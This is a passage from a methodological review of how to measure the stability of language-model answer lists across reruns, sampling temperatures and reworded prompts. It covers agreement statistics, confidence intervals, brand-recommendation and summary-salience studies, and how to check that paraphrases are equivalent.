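With enough runs, researchers can compare inclusion frequencies instead of lists. In the formulas below, u and v are the two profiles with each score divided by its profile's total, and m is the average of u and v.

| Statistic | Formula | Range | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | covariance of q and r / product of their standard deviations | −1 to 1 | an equal shift or rescaling of all scores |
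| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of the items' ranks | −1 to 1 | the size of the gaps between items |
| Mean absolute difference | sum of \|q − r\| / number of items | 0 to 1 | whether the order changed |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½Σu log₂(u/m) + ½Σv log₂(v/m) | 0 to 1 (0 means identical) | a proportional change in all scores |

In the earlier "sea" example, rewording the prompt changed model A's scores for water, beach and salt from 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The Spearman correlation is 1 because the order stayed the same, and the Pearson correlation is 0.98. The mean absolute difference is 0.1.

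Mean absolute difference is the easiest of the four to relate to a claim, because it has the same units as the scores. It still needs a baseline, because estimates vary even when nothing has changed. If a model names an item in half its runs on average, two separate estimates from 30 runs each will differ by about 0.10.

A few items with very high scores can largely determine the Pearson correlation, whereas the Spearman correlation gives a swap between rare items as much weight as a swap at the top. Chance alone often reorders rare items, such as one named in two of 50 runs and another named in three, so the Spearman correlation can make a profile look unstable even when its leading items are stable.

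Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the two profiles as shares of all mentions, so it would be 0 if a longer list doubled every item's inclusion frequency. The divergence tends to be too high in small samples because chance differences inflate it. Some software returns its square root, so a divergence of 0.27 would appear as 0.52.

RBO can also compare profiles if the researcher ranks the items by inclusion frequency. Ties are then common, as with poverty and disease in the four-run example. Breaking ties alphabetically would put tied items in the same order in both rankings and make the rankings look more similar than they are. Corsi and Urbano found this kind of inflation when they broke ties in search results by document number. They recommend different versions of RBO depending on whether one of the rankings serves as a reference. When comparing two wordings of a question, neither is usually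 the reference, so the version without a reference fits better.

*A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides software that averages over every possible way of breaking the ties. This avoids the inflation, but a ranking with ties then scores below 1 even against itself.

### Items that no run names

Before calculating most of these statistics, the researcher has to decide which items to include. Suppose the coding list contains 100 world problems, and the four runs named only five of them. Runs 1 and 2 disagree about two items, because only run 1 named war and only run 2 named disease. They agree on 60% of the five named items but on 98% of all 100. Even two lists of three items with nothing in common would agree on 94 of the 100.

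The same happens with profiles. In the table below, runs 1 and 2 form one profile and runs 3 and 4 form another, although all four came from the same prompt.

| Statistic | Five named items | With 95 items that no run named |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | −0.03 | 0.74 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.07 | 0.69 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.27 | 0.27 |

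The extra items make two apparently unrelated profiles look fairly similar without adding any information about what the model named. In a more extreme case, two profiles could rank five items in opposite orders, for a Spearman correlation of −1. Adding 95 unnamed items would raise the correlation above 0.99, because all 95 tie for last place in both profiles. The unnamed items don't change the Jensen–Shannon divergence, since an item with a share of zero in both profiles adds nothing to the sum.

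Agreement still depends on which items are counted, even after correcting for chance. For runs 1 and 2, Cohen's kappa is −0.33 on the four items that at least one of them named, 0.17 on the five items from all four runs, and 0.66 on the full list of 100. Jack and colleagues decided against using kappa to compare their two judges for a related reason. Their data contained only brands that at least one judge had found, so there were no shared absences from which to estimate chance agreement.

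With a very long coding list, kappa corrects for very little. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* derives kappa's limit as one type of agreement grows without bound, when the two codings disagree in only one direction. The same reasoning with disagreements in both directions gives a limit of twice the number of shared items divided by the combined length of the lists. For runs 1 and 2 this is 4/6, or 0.67, the share of each list that also appears in the other.

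One solution is to report agreement on named and unnamed items separately, as planned in *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines* for "yes" and "no" ratings of journal policies. Another is to fix the set of items before looking at the comparison. Choosing the items that scored highest under the original prompt would bias the comparison, because some of them scored high by luck and will tend to score lower when measured again. Choosing items from a separate set of runs avoids this.

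Rare items are a problem even when a study compares everything each prompt produced over many runs, because some will be missing from one set by chance. *CPAG*, a paper on genetic software, uses a version of Jaccard similarity from Chao and colleagues that estimates how many shared items the samples missed. This measure could suit open lists with many rare answers, but a study would still need a rerun baseline.

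### Agreement across many runs

Krippendorff's alpha can compare any number of runs at once:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A chance-corrected agreement coefficient equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it can be negative. Researchers developed it for human coders who sort the same material into categories. To apply it to lists, they can treat each run as a coder who marks every item as named or not named.

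On the five named items in the four-run example, two runs disagree about an item 47% of the time on average, compared with 51% by chance, so alpha is 0.08. Including the 95 unnamed items raises alpha to 0.60, and adding more would never raise it above 0.61, the average share of items that two runs have in common. With many unnamed items, alpha, like kappa, is close to simple overlap but harder to interpret.

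Alpha is more useful when each run gives one answer to each of many cues. In a free-association study, the first word given to each cue could be the category. Alpha would then measure how much more often runs agree on their answers to cues such as "sea" or "dog" than they would if answers were paired with cues at random.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) applies to numerical scores, such as inclusion frequencies under several wordings. It estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. Its two main versions treat a general shift in the scores differently:

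Consistency = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

Absolute agreement = item variance / (item variance + wording variance + error variance)

Suppose water, beach and salt have inclusion frequencies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 under one wording, and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 under another that leads to shorter answers. The consistency ICC is 1 because every frequency fell by the same amount, but the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.82 because the fall counts as disagreement. ICC values usually lie between 0 and 1, though estimates can be negative.

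*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains when to measure consistency and when to measure absolute agreement. If researchers want to rank faces and pick the most attractive, it matters little that one rater scores every face higher. If they want faces that score above a fixed level, the raters must also agree on the level. Similarly, a claim that the model names water more readily than salt requires only consistency, but a claim that it names salt in at least a quarter of its answers requires absolute agreement.

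Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both the consistency and absolute-agreement versions, along with a simpler version that does not separate the effect of wording from other errors. Similar consistency and absolute-agreement values suggest that no wording systematically raises or lowers the scores. A consistency value clearly above the absolute-agreement value suggests that at least one wording does, and the simpler version is then misleading. If every answer has the same number of distinct items, the total of all scores is fixed, so the consistency and absolute-agreement values can differ much only if the researcher has analysed a selection of items.

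The ICC also depends on which items are in the analysis. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* defines reliability as the ability to tell objects apart, and agreement as the degree to which scores are identical. Items with similar scores are hard to tell apart, so they can produce a low ICC even if no score changes by more than 0.02. Adding unnamed items has the opposite effect, raising the consistency ICC from −0.07 to 0.69 in the comparison of runs 1 and 2 with runs 3 and 4.

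A paper should also state whether its ICC describes a single measurement or an average of several. The same data can give a consistency of 0.5 for a single measurement and 0.91 for an average over ten wordings. Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic in psychology, is the consistency ICC for an average, so it also ignores general shifts. The ICC is a special case of the generalizability coefficient, as Żatuchin notes in *The Dice Roll Method*. The first version of that paper reported ICC values that did not reproduce and had to be removed.

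### The Prompt Stability Score

*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2025) adapts Krippendorff's alpha to studies that use a model to classify texts. In one task, GPT-3.5 guesses whether a Republican or Democratic senator wrote each tweet in a set. Reliability studies with human coders check whether one coder repeats the same decisions and whether different coders agree. Barrie and colleagues replace the first check with reruns of one prompt and the second with paraphrases of it, then calculate alpha for each.

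For the rerun score, the model classified up to 500 texts 30 times. For the paraphrase score, an automatic paraphrasing program produced ten variants of the prompt at each of 25 temperature settings. The researchers deliberately included high settings, which produced looser and sometimes garbled paraphrases, to see where the classifications broke down. A low score for garbled prompts shows little, but they regard a low score for coherent paraphrases as a sign that the design is fragile. They set no pass mark but advise looking for the cause when a score falls below 0.8.

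Every paraphrase kept the same instruction about answer format, so the score reflects only changes in the task description. Format still affected the results. In one task, GPT-3.5 had to assign a numeric code to people's answers about the most important issue facing the country. It sometimes wrote "This text is about the environment" instead of the code 40, which lowered the score until the researchers filtered out such responses.

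The score is poorly suited to free listing. A classification task has many texts and a fixed set of categories, while a question such as "Name the world's biggest problem" is a single case with open categories. With only one case, observed and expected disagreement are always equal, so alpha is 0 even if 99 of 100 runs answer "climate", and it is undefined if all 100 do. Alpha would work for the first responses to many association cues, as described above, but it would not use the rest of each list.

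The rerun score is also needed to interpret the paraphrase score. An alpha of 0.75 across paraphrases suggests that wording had a large effect if reruns of the original prompt score 0.95, but no effect if they also score 0.75.

### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

When each profile comes from a limited number of runs, random error lowers the correlation between them. Charles Spearman proposed a correction for this in 1904:

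corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first profile × reliability of the second)

The reliability of a profile is its correlation with another profile from the same prompt and the same number of runs. Suppose the original and reworded prompts produce profiles that correlate at 0.60, with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70. The square root of 0.80 × 0.70 is about 0.75, so a rewording with no effect would give an observed correlation of about 0.75. Dividing 0.60 by 0.75 gives a corrected correlation of 0.80. The rewording still seems to have changed the profile, but by less than it appeared to before the correction.

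The usual way to estimate reliability from 50 runs of a prompt is to split them into two halves of 25 and correlate the two salience profiles. This underestimates the reliability of the full profile, since each half has only 25 runs. The standard adjustment is 2h / (1 + h), where h is the correlation between the halves, so 0.67 becomes 0.80.

The correction becomes unstable when reliability is low. With reliability estimates of 0.60 and 0.50, the corrected correlation in the example would have been 1.10, but a true correlation can't exceed 1. In the four-run example, the two halves correlate at −0.07 on the named items, so the formula can't give a sensible answer. Collecting more runs is better than relying on a large correction.

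The correction also assumes that the errors in the two profiles are unrelated. Fresh contexts make this plausible for random sampling error, but a coding error can affect both profiles in the same way. The false matches for "EY" described earlier would have raised both the correlation between wordings and the apparent reliability of each. Adding unnamed items would also inflate these figures.

A corrected correlation of 1 would mean that two underlying profiles have a perfect linear relationship, but they could still differ in overall level. The correlation also describes long-run frequencies, so it is a poor guide to how different two individual answers will look to a user.

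### Confidence intervals

Running each of 50 prompts 30 times gives 435 pairs of runs per prompt and 21,750 in total, but these pairs are not independent. Each run belongs to 29 pairs, so one unusual answer affects all 29. More importantly, all the pairs from one prompt reflect how varied the answers to that question are.

Suppose the average Jaccard similarity has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, and individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.25. Treating all pairs as independent would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.003, whereas using the 50 prompts as the units gives about 0.055. Running each prompt more often would shrink the first margin further, but it would not show how similar the results would be for a new prompt.

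A *clustered bootstrap* takes this into account. The researcher draws whole topics with replacement, instead of individual lists as described earlier, and keeps all the prompts and runs for each topic. The middle 95% of perhaps 1,000 results forms the confidence interval. Paraphrases have to stay together because "best CRM" and "top CRM", two requests for customer-management software, are likely to bring up many of the same brands.

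Jack and colleagues resampled groups of related prompts in this way. Even with about 6,000 paraphrase runs, their interval for minor rewordings was roughly 15 percentage points wide. They compared this interval with the range of rerun baselines across four model settings, but that range is not a confidence interval. They could have measured the uncertainty of the gap between rerun and paraphrase results by resampling topics that had both and recalculating the gap each time.

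In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin similarly resamples whole combinations of model and prompt. Barrie and colleagues resample the texts that the model classified, which suits a claim about other texts of the same kind. However, the interval formula in their appendix also divides by the square root of the number of iterations, so rerunning the prompt would narrow the interval even though every iteration uses the same texts.

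If a study concerns only one prompt, the researcher can resample its runs, but the resulting interval applies only to that prompt. A resample may include the same run twice, and comparing that run with itself would give a similarity of 1, so the researcher needs to leave out such pairs.

Resampling can also produce patterns unrelated to the model. The first version of *The Dice Roll Method* compared several types of curve to describe how quickly the standard error fell as the number of runs grew. Żatuchin later dropped the comparison because the method drew its blocks of runs independently, which gives the expected curve the same shape for any data.

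## Repeating the same prompt with different seeds

Running the same prompt again is the simplest reliability test, and it provides a baseline for other comparisons. Answers can differ between runs because a new seed changes the random draws, the hardware introduces small numerical differences, and the provider may change a hosted model. Same-day reruns differ mostly because of the seed and hardware, but reruns weeks apart can also differ because the model has changed, so a study should report the two separately.

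### Temperature and truncation

How much difference a new seed makes depends on the *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before each draw. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Here are invented probabilities for the first word after the cue "sea":

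| First word | T = 0.3 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.985 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| ocean | 0.010 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| beach | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| waves | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| salt | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The model is the same in every column, but over 100 runs "salt" would come first about 5 times at a temperature of 1, about 11 times at 2 and almost never at 0.3. Temperature doesn't change the order of the words when the model chooses a single token, because raising probabilities to a positive power keeps the larger ones larger. It can change the order of words made of several tokens. It can also change the order of inclusion frequencies for words in whole lists, where each word depends on the ones before it.

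Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. With T = 1 and a top-p of 0.9, the software would keep "water", "ocean", "beach" and "waves", which add up to 0.95, and drop "salt", which could then never come first. An inclusion frequency therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, so a paper that omits those settings describes the measurement incompletely.

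Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, measured how temperature affects free association. They followed the procedure of the "LLM World of Words" with a sample of 490 cues, running each cue 100 times at each of four temperatures. Abramski and colleagues, who created that dataset, had not reported the temperature they used and did not supply it on request. Preliminary experiments led Rodriguez and colleagues to doubt that it was the default of 1. Some of the differences in how varied the models' responses are in that dataset could therefore be due to the unreported temperature.

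The new study counted how many different first words each model gave per cue and scored how typical those words were of people's answers. The typicality score is how many standard deviations the share of people who gave a word is above or below the average share for all human answers to that cue. People's own answers average 1.67 because common answers are counted more often.

| Source | Temperature | Different first words per cue | Typicality |
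|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

Mistral came close to human variety only at a temperature of 2, when its answers were much less typical. Qwen, the largest of the three, hardly varied at any setting. At a temperature of 1 it gave an average of 1.4 different words per cue, so more than half of the cues must have produced the same first word in all 100 runs. For "beach" that word was "sand", which 47% of people gave. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single prototypical person and suggest that its size may explain the pattern. But Qwen was the only larger model they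 tested and it comes from a different developer, so they can't separate the effect of size from differences in training.

Qwen's first responses would be extremely consistent across reruns, but they provide almost no information about its weaker associations. The researchers also collected second and third words but analysed only the first.

A rerun baseline also applies only to the temperature at which it was measured. Mistral produced five times as many different first words at temperature 1 as at 0.3, so a baseline measured at 0.3 would make ordinary variation at 1 look like an effect of the prompt.

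### Numerical differences at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the seed should have no effect and every run should be identical. In practice, some runs still differ because the arithmetic can vary between runs.

Computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Servers process requests in batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software chooses the order of addition according to the shape of the calculation. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores when it runs alone than when it runs in a batch. If the two leading tokens have almost equal scores, the difference can change which one ranks first.

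*The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes a fuller version of this explanation to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which published it in 2025. Rounding alone would not make runs differ, since a server that repeats exactly the same calculation can get exactly the same result. But the batch changes depending on how many other people's requests arrive at the same moment. Fixing the seed controls the random draws but not the batch.

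In the "sea" example, rounding errors are too small to move "ocean" from 15% past "water" at 60%. Near-ties are more likely when a model has several almost equally good answers, as it might for the third item in a list of the world's biggest problems. One swapped token can then change the rest of the list.

Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can reduce these differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that a higher-precision number format (FP32) largely removed them. The paper also varied the hardware and found that, on one type of processor, the probability of the leading token generally varied more with four processors than with two, while larger batches made it vary less. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) regards exactly repeatable output as an engineering problem that developers can solve,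 with some loss of speed. People who use a hosted model usually cannot control how the company batches their requests.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the problem as a shift in token probabilities, which could also matter above temperature zero. For salience scores, the shift is probably small compared with the variation from random sampling. If it moved "water" from 0.600 to 0.601, a researcher would need about 240,000 runs to reduce the standard error to 0.001.

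Setting the temperature to zero is therefore a poor substitute for repeated sampling. It returns the same list nearly every time, and when the list does change, the change reflects server load more than how readily the model names each item.

### Identical lists and steadier frequencies

Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the audience-research company SparkToro, described a test of AI brand recommendations in the company's webinar *Office Hours* (2026). He ran it with Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that 600 volunteers put a shared set of 12 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. The prompts asked for recommendations on subjects such as chef's knives, cancer hospitals and science fiction novels. Each prompt was run 60 to 100 times on each platform,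 for a total of 2,961 runs, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*.

Two answers to the same prompt contained the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, and the same list in the same order about 0.1% of the time. In the webinar, Fishkin said that people would have to ask Google's AI 124 times to get the same list twice, and 1,429 times to get it in the same order. If 1 in 124 is the chance that any two answers match, a repeat would turn up much sooner, because 100 answers form 4,950 pairs, and about 40 of those would match.

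Exact match is also a very strict test for these lists, which ranged from two or three names to more than ten. Suppose a model draws on ten brands and independently names each one in 70% of its answers. Two answers will both include or both omit a given brand 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so they will agree on all ten only 0.4% of the time. That is even rarer than 1 in 124, although the inclusion frequencies never change. Measures of partial overlap show more agreement, such as the Jaccard values of 0.50 to 0.61 between reruns in the study by Jack and colleagues.

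The three most-mentioned brands for each prompt appeared, on average, in 64% of ChatGPT's answers, 68% of Google's and 73% of Claude's, with standard deviations near 20 percentage points. The City of Hope hospital appeared in 69 of ChatGPT's 71 answers about cancer care. The type of question mattered more than the platform. Nine businesses in total appeared in answers about Los Angeles Volvo dealers, while more than 200 novels appeared in Google's answers about science fiction.

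To show that inclusion frequencies are stable, and not just high, the researchers would need two separate sets of runs with similar frequencies. Fishkin said that results looked much the same from hour to hour and day to day, but he gave no statistic for this. With 71 runs, a brand at 64% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so a second set could differ noticeably by chance.

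First-mention share can be informative even when the order of recommendations changes from run to run, just as inclusion frequency can when the lists change. Fishkin, however, concluded that the order is random and that companies should ignore it. City of Hope came first in only about a third of the ChatGPT answers, so any single ranking is unreliable. But if those answers typically named at least five hospitals, a random order would have put it first in a fifth of them or fewer.

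The volunteers used their normal settings. Search Engine Journal reports that this was deliberate, to capture the variation that real users see. The answers they got could therefore also differ because of their accounts, locations or model versions, so the figures probably overstate the effect of a new seed alone. The study has not been peer reviewed, and both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Fishkin says he expected tracking to prove pointless, but the night before the webinar SparkToro had launched a feature that suggests prompts to track.

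### Salience in repeated summaries

Summaries allow a more controlled test, because the researcher knows which items the model could have included. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* assumes that a model with a tight word limit will drop the least important information first. It asked 13 models to summarise texts in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The texts were 200 abstracts of medical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics and 90 meeting transcripts.

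To score the summaries, the researchers used GPT-4o to write questions that most texts of a given type would answer, such as what a trial's main intervention was. They merged questions with the same meaning, leaving 10 to 21 for each type of text. Another model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into small factual claims. A third model checked which claims the summary supported. If the summary supported three out of six, the question scored 0.5. A question is more salient if shorter summaries still answer it. For example, the focus of a medical trial appeared even in 10-word summaries, while the study design mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more.

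Each model summarised every document five times at each length, at a temperature of 0.3. Krippendorff's alpha for agreement between these runs on individual claims was about 0.80 for the medical abstracts and about 0.75 for the other texts, so runs disagreed about a fifth to a quarter as often as they would by chance. Agreement fell slightly as the summaries got longer. The researchers suspect that each document has a number of less important points, and that a longer limit gives the model more freedom over which to include. Lists may behave similarly, with later items changing more between runs than early ones, although a list prompt doesn't supply the items in advance as a document does.

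The scores for whole questions were far more stable, with correlations of at least 0.96 between runs for 200-word summaries when each question's score was averaged over all documents of a type. The researchers take this as a sign that models summarise in a highly deterministic way. However, their baseline of random summaries also reached an average of 0.92, and as much as 0.96 on the computational linguistics texts. Documents probably discuss some topics at greater length than others, so even random excerpts cover those topics more often, and averaging over 90 to 200 documents makes the pattern very steady. Much of the 0.96 correlation therefore comes from the documents and the averaging, and the agreement on individual claims is better evidence that the models select content consistently.

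The researchers also asked the models directly to rate each question's importance from 1 to 5, and repeated this five times. The correlation between repetitions averaged 0.20 for OLMo, the least consistent of the models listed, and 0.76 for GPT-4o. The ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with the summary scores (0.12 to 0.56). The two methods were tested under different conditions, which may explain some of the apparently large gap in consistency between them. The researchers shuffled the questions before each repetition of the ratings, so those results include any effect of order as well as the seed. Each rating was also a single judgement, whereas each summary score averaged many documents.

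All these results come from a temperature of 0.3. On the medical abstracts, the researchers also tried 20 temperatures between 0 and 1 with the open models. At higher temperatures, the lengths of summaries of the same document varied by up to 10%. Longer summaries also became slightly less likely to keep everything in the shorter ones, by 1% to 9% in models that followed the length limits well. The researchers did not report how agreement between runs changed.

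### Split halves and a later retest

Żatuchin's study of 250 brand questions also shows how much averaging can raise a reliability figure. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI, used a temperature of 0.3 and compared February runs 1, 3 and 5 with runs 2 and 4. The average inclusion frequencies of the 50 brands correlated at 0.998 between the two sets of runs.

Each of these averages covers 50 questions and three systems, so even the smaller half draws on nearly 300 answers per brand. The brands also differ widely, with Deloitte at 0.749 and many others below 0.2, so their order is easy to reproduce. Results for individual questions were less consistent. The sets of brands named in different runs had a Jaccard similarity of 0.79 to 0.84. The most-named brand was the same in both halves for 78% to 88% of the questions, depending on the system. The averages are therefore reliable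 enough to show whether a system generally favours Deloitte over Roland Berger, but finding out which firm it favours for a particular task requires the less consistent question-level results.

When Żatuchin repeated the study in September, the average inclusion frequencies had a Spearman correlation of 0.994 with those from February. The leading brand was unchanged in all five industries. Agreement on individual questions differed more between the systems:

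| Agreement on individual questions | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Perplexity sonar-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top brand in both halves of February | 78.4% | 88.0% | 77.6% |
| Same top brand in February and September | 86.4% | 91.6% | 73.6% |
| Jaccard similarity of brands, February and September | 0.886 | 0.882 | 0.672 |

Answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini appear to agree more across six months than within the same day. This is probably because the six-month comparison uses up to five answers per question on each date, while the same-day comparison uses halves of only two or three answers, which chance affects more. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of runs. Agreement between Perplexity's answers fell over the six months despite the larger samples, which suggests that something other than chance changed.

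The cause is hard to identify. Perplexity searches the web for every answer, so the pages it found may have changed. Its answers were also about a third shorter in September, when the study used a low setting for how much retrieved text the system considers. The February records include neither that setting nor the version names that the systems returned. In September, OpenAI returned a dated version of GPT-5.2, but Google and Perplexity returned only general model names, which a company can keep while changing the underlying model. A researcher who plans a retest should record the returned version, the date and every setting from the start. Even then, a company may change a hosted model without users being able to tell.

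### How precision grows with more runs

If runs are independent, the standard error of an inclusion frequency follows from the binomial distribution:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

Here p is the underlying inclusion frequency and N is the number of runs. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard error.

| Runs | Margin if p = 0.5 | Margin if p = 0.1 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.20 | ±0.12 |
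| 100 | ±0.10 | ±0.06 |
| 400 | ±0.05 | ±0.03 |
| 1,600 | ±0.025 | ±0.015 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many runs. With only five runs, the margin at p = 0.5 would be roughly ±0.44, which is why the brand and summary studies rely so heavily on averaging over questions or documents. Comparing two frequencies requires even more runs. If each frequency comes from 100 runs and is near 0.5, the margin for their difference is ±0.14.

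The formula fails for items that appear in nearly all runs or almost none. If "salt" appears in none of 50 runs, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never produces the word. The Wilson interval, which Żatuchin uses for percentages, extends from 0 to about 0.07 in this case.

The formula also gives too small a margin if runs resemble each other for reasons other than the prompt. The volunteers in the brand test collected an average of about five answers each. If several answers to one prompt came from the same account, they would share its settings and history, so 100 answers would contain less information than 100 independent runs.

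More runs reduce only the error that comes from sampling. Suppose that different fair wordings of a question would give "poverty" inclusion frequencies that average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.08. A study that uses one of these wordings has two sources of error, and their variances add:

total error = √(0.08² + 0.5 × 0.5 / N)

The total error is 0.128 with 25 runs, 0.094 with 100 and 0.080 with 10,000. It can't fall below 0.08, because every run uses the same wording and so has the same shift. After 10,000 runs, the study would report a margin of only ±0.01 around its estimate, which would be correct for that wording but far too narrow for the question in general. The shift can't be detected from those 10,000 answers, so the researcher has to run other wordings to estimate the 0.08, even if that leaves fewer runs for each.

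## Rewording the instruction

To measure how much a salience score depends on wording, a researcher needs several prompts with the same meaning. Such prompts are harder to write than they seem, because replacing a word with a common synonym often changes the request slightly.

### Three ways to ask for associations

Suppose the cue is "blood". "Write the first words that come to mind" calls for whatever turns up soonest, so "red" is a good answer. "Write words you associate with blood" allows the same answers in any order, so a model could reasonably put "red" last. "Write the most related words" requires a judgement about closeness, and a careful answer might be "plasma, vein, artery", without "red". If a model's salience profile changed when the third instruction replaced the first, this might only mean that the model follows both instructions correctly.

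Published prompts blend these requests. Abramski and colleagues asked for "the first 3 words you associate" to the cue, which combines the first two. Schiekiera and colleagues asked models for five associations, ordered "by how quickly they come to mind (first = strongest)". A model takes about as long to write one word as another, so it can probably follow this instruction only by ranking the words by strength. First-mention share under this prompt could therefore partly measure which associations the model rates as strong.

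Category-listing prompts also vary in wording. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* used "Name as many different animals as you can", which makes a long and varied list the goal. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) asked GPT-4o for "as many words that come to your mind" in a category, which puts more weight on spontaneous responses.

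Researchers can also change an instruction slightly when they adapt a human task for a model. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, France and Albinsson (2026) compared the associations that students and six models gave for five American cities. The students could give up to four "impressions, words, images, associations, or feelings". The models had to give "four different descriptive adjectives or short phrases". Students wrote "beignets" about New Orleans, while Gemini 2.5 Flash produced compounds such as "beignetfueled". France and Albinsson suggest that such differences in style come from how people and models generate responses. But the models' prompt asked for adjectives, and the version that produced these compounds also told Gemini to be creative and used a temperature of 1.8.

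### Building and checking a set of paraphrases

Jack and colleagues varied their brand questions in five ways and classed each change as cosmetic or constraint-adding. Cosmetic changes should leave the buyer's question the same, while constraint-adding ones narrow or shift it. Their examples involve customer-management software (CRM) and software sold as an online service (SaaS).

| Change | Example | Group |
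|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "best CRM" and "top CRM" | cosmetic |
| Sentence form | "what are the best CRMs?" and "recommend a CRM" | cosmetic |
| Modifier | "CRM" and "AI CRM" | constraint-adding |
| Region or language | "best CRM in the UK" and "best CRM in Germany" | constraint-adding |
| Specificity | "CRM" and "CRM for SaaS" | constraint-adding |

A simple test of equivalence is whether every good answer to one question would be an equally good answer to the other. The last three pairs fail this test, since a product that suits British buyers may not be available in German. The first two pairs come closer, but "top" can mean best-selling as well as best. "Recommend a CRM" could also call for one product, while "what are the best CRMs?" calls for several. If a model named one brand for the first question and the same brand plus four others for the second, the Jaccard similarity would be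 only 0.2 even though the answers don't conflict.

Rewordings can also add a request by accident. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to list uses for a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times. An automated system scored the ideas' originality from 1 to 5. The baseline prompt began "Think of all kinds of things you could do with a plastic bottle." A version meant to change only the phrasing asked for "inventive, unusual, or imaginative ideas that go beyond typical uses".

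Haase and colleagues' version with minor rewordings scored higher than the baseline in all 12 models, averaging 3.63 against 3.49, though they judge the two to be on a par. Another version, meant to change only the order of the information, also asked for "inventive, surprising, or resourceful purposes" and scored higher than the baseline in 11 of the 12. A version full of typing errors, which added no request, averaged 3.48. The models seem to have responded more to the extra request for originality than to the change of surface form.

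The scores don't show which ideas recurred, so we can't tell from them whether the salience of any particular use changed. But the new phrasing lengthened GPT-5.2's lists from an average of 177 ideas to 230, and longer lists tend to raise inclusion frequencies.

Automatic rewriting can easily produce many variants, but someone still has to check them. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 12,000 instructions using five strategies. Only one was a strict paraphrase, while the others added irrelevant background, changed the tone, introduced vague terms such as "roughly", or inserted typing errors. They then measured how far each rewrite moved the instruction's embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so software can compare it with others.

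The typing errors moved the embedding furthest, by about 0.36 on average, although a reader could still tell what the instruction meant. The vague terms moved it least, by about 0.07, even though "roughly 100 words" is a different request from "100 words". Xie and colleagues used the distances to show that their strategies covered a range of intensities. If they had used them to test whether variants were equivalent, they would have rejected harmless variants and accepted ones that changed the task.

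Human judges are a better check, provided they did not write the prompts and have not seen the answers. Each judge could read pairs of wordings, mixed with some pairs that clearly differ in meaning, and decide whether the same answers would suit both. Before collecting data, the researchers could drop any pair the judges disagree on. Neither Jack and colleagues nor Haase and colleagues describe such a check.

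Language models could do some of the judging, though perhaps not equally well for every feature of a prompt. In *Ask Again* (2026), a study of how answer lists vary, four models rated the features of each prompt three times. Based on these ratings, the researchers kept subjectivity and requested list size in their analysis but excluded specificity and ambiguity, which are among the features that matter most for deciding whether two wordings ask the same thing.

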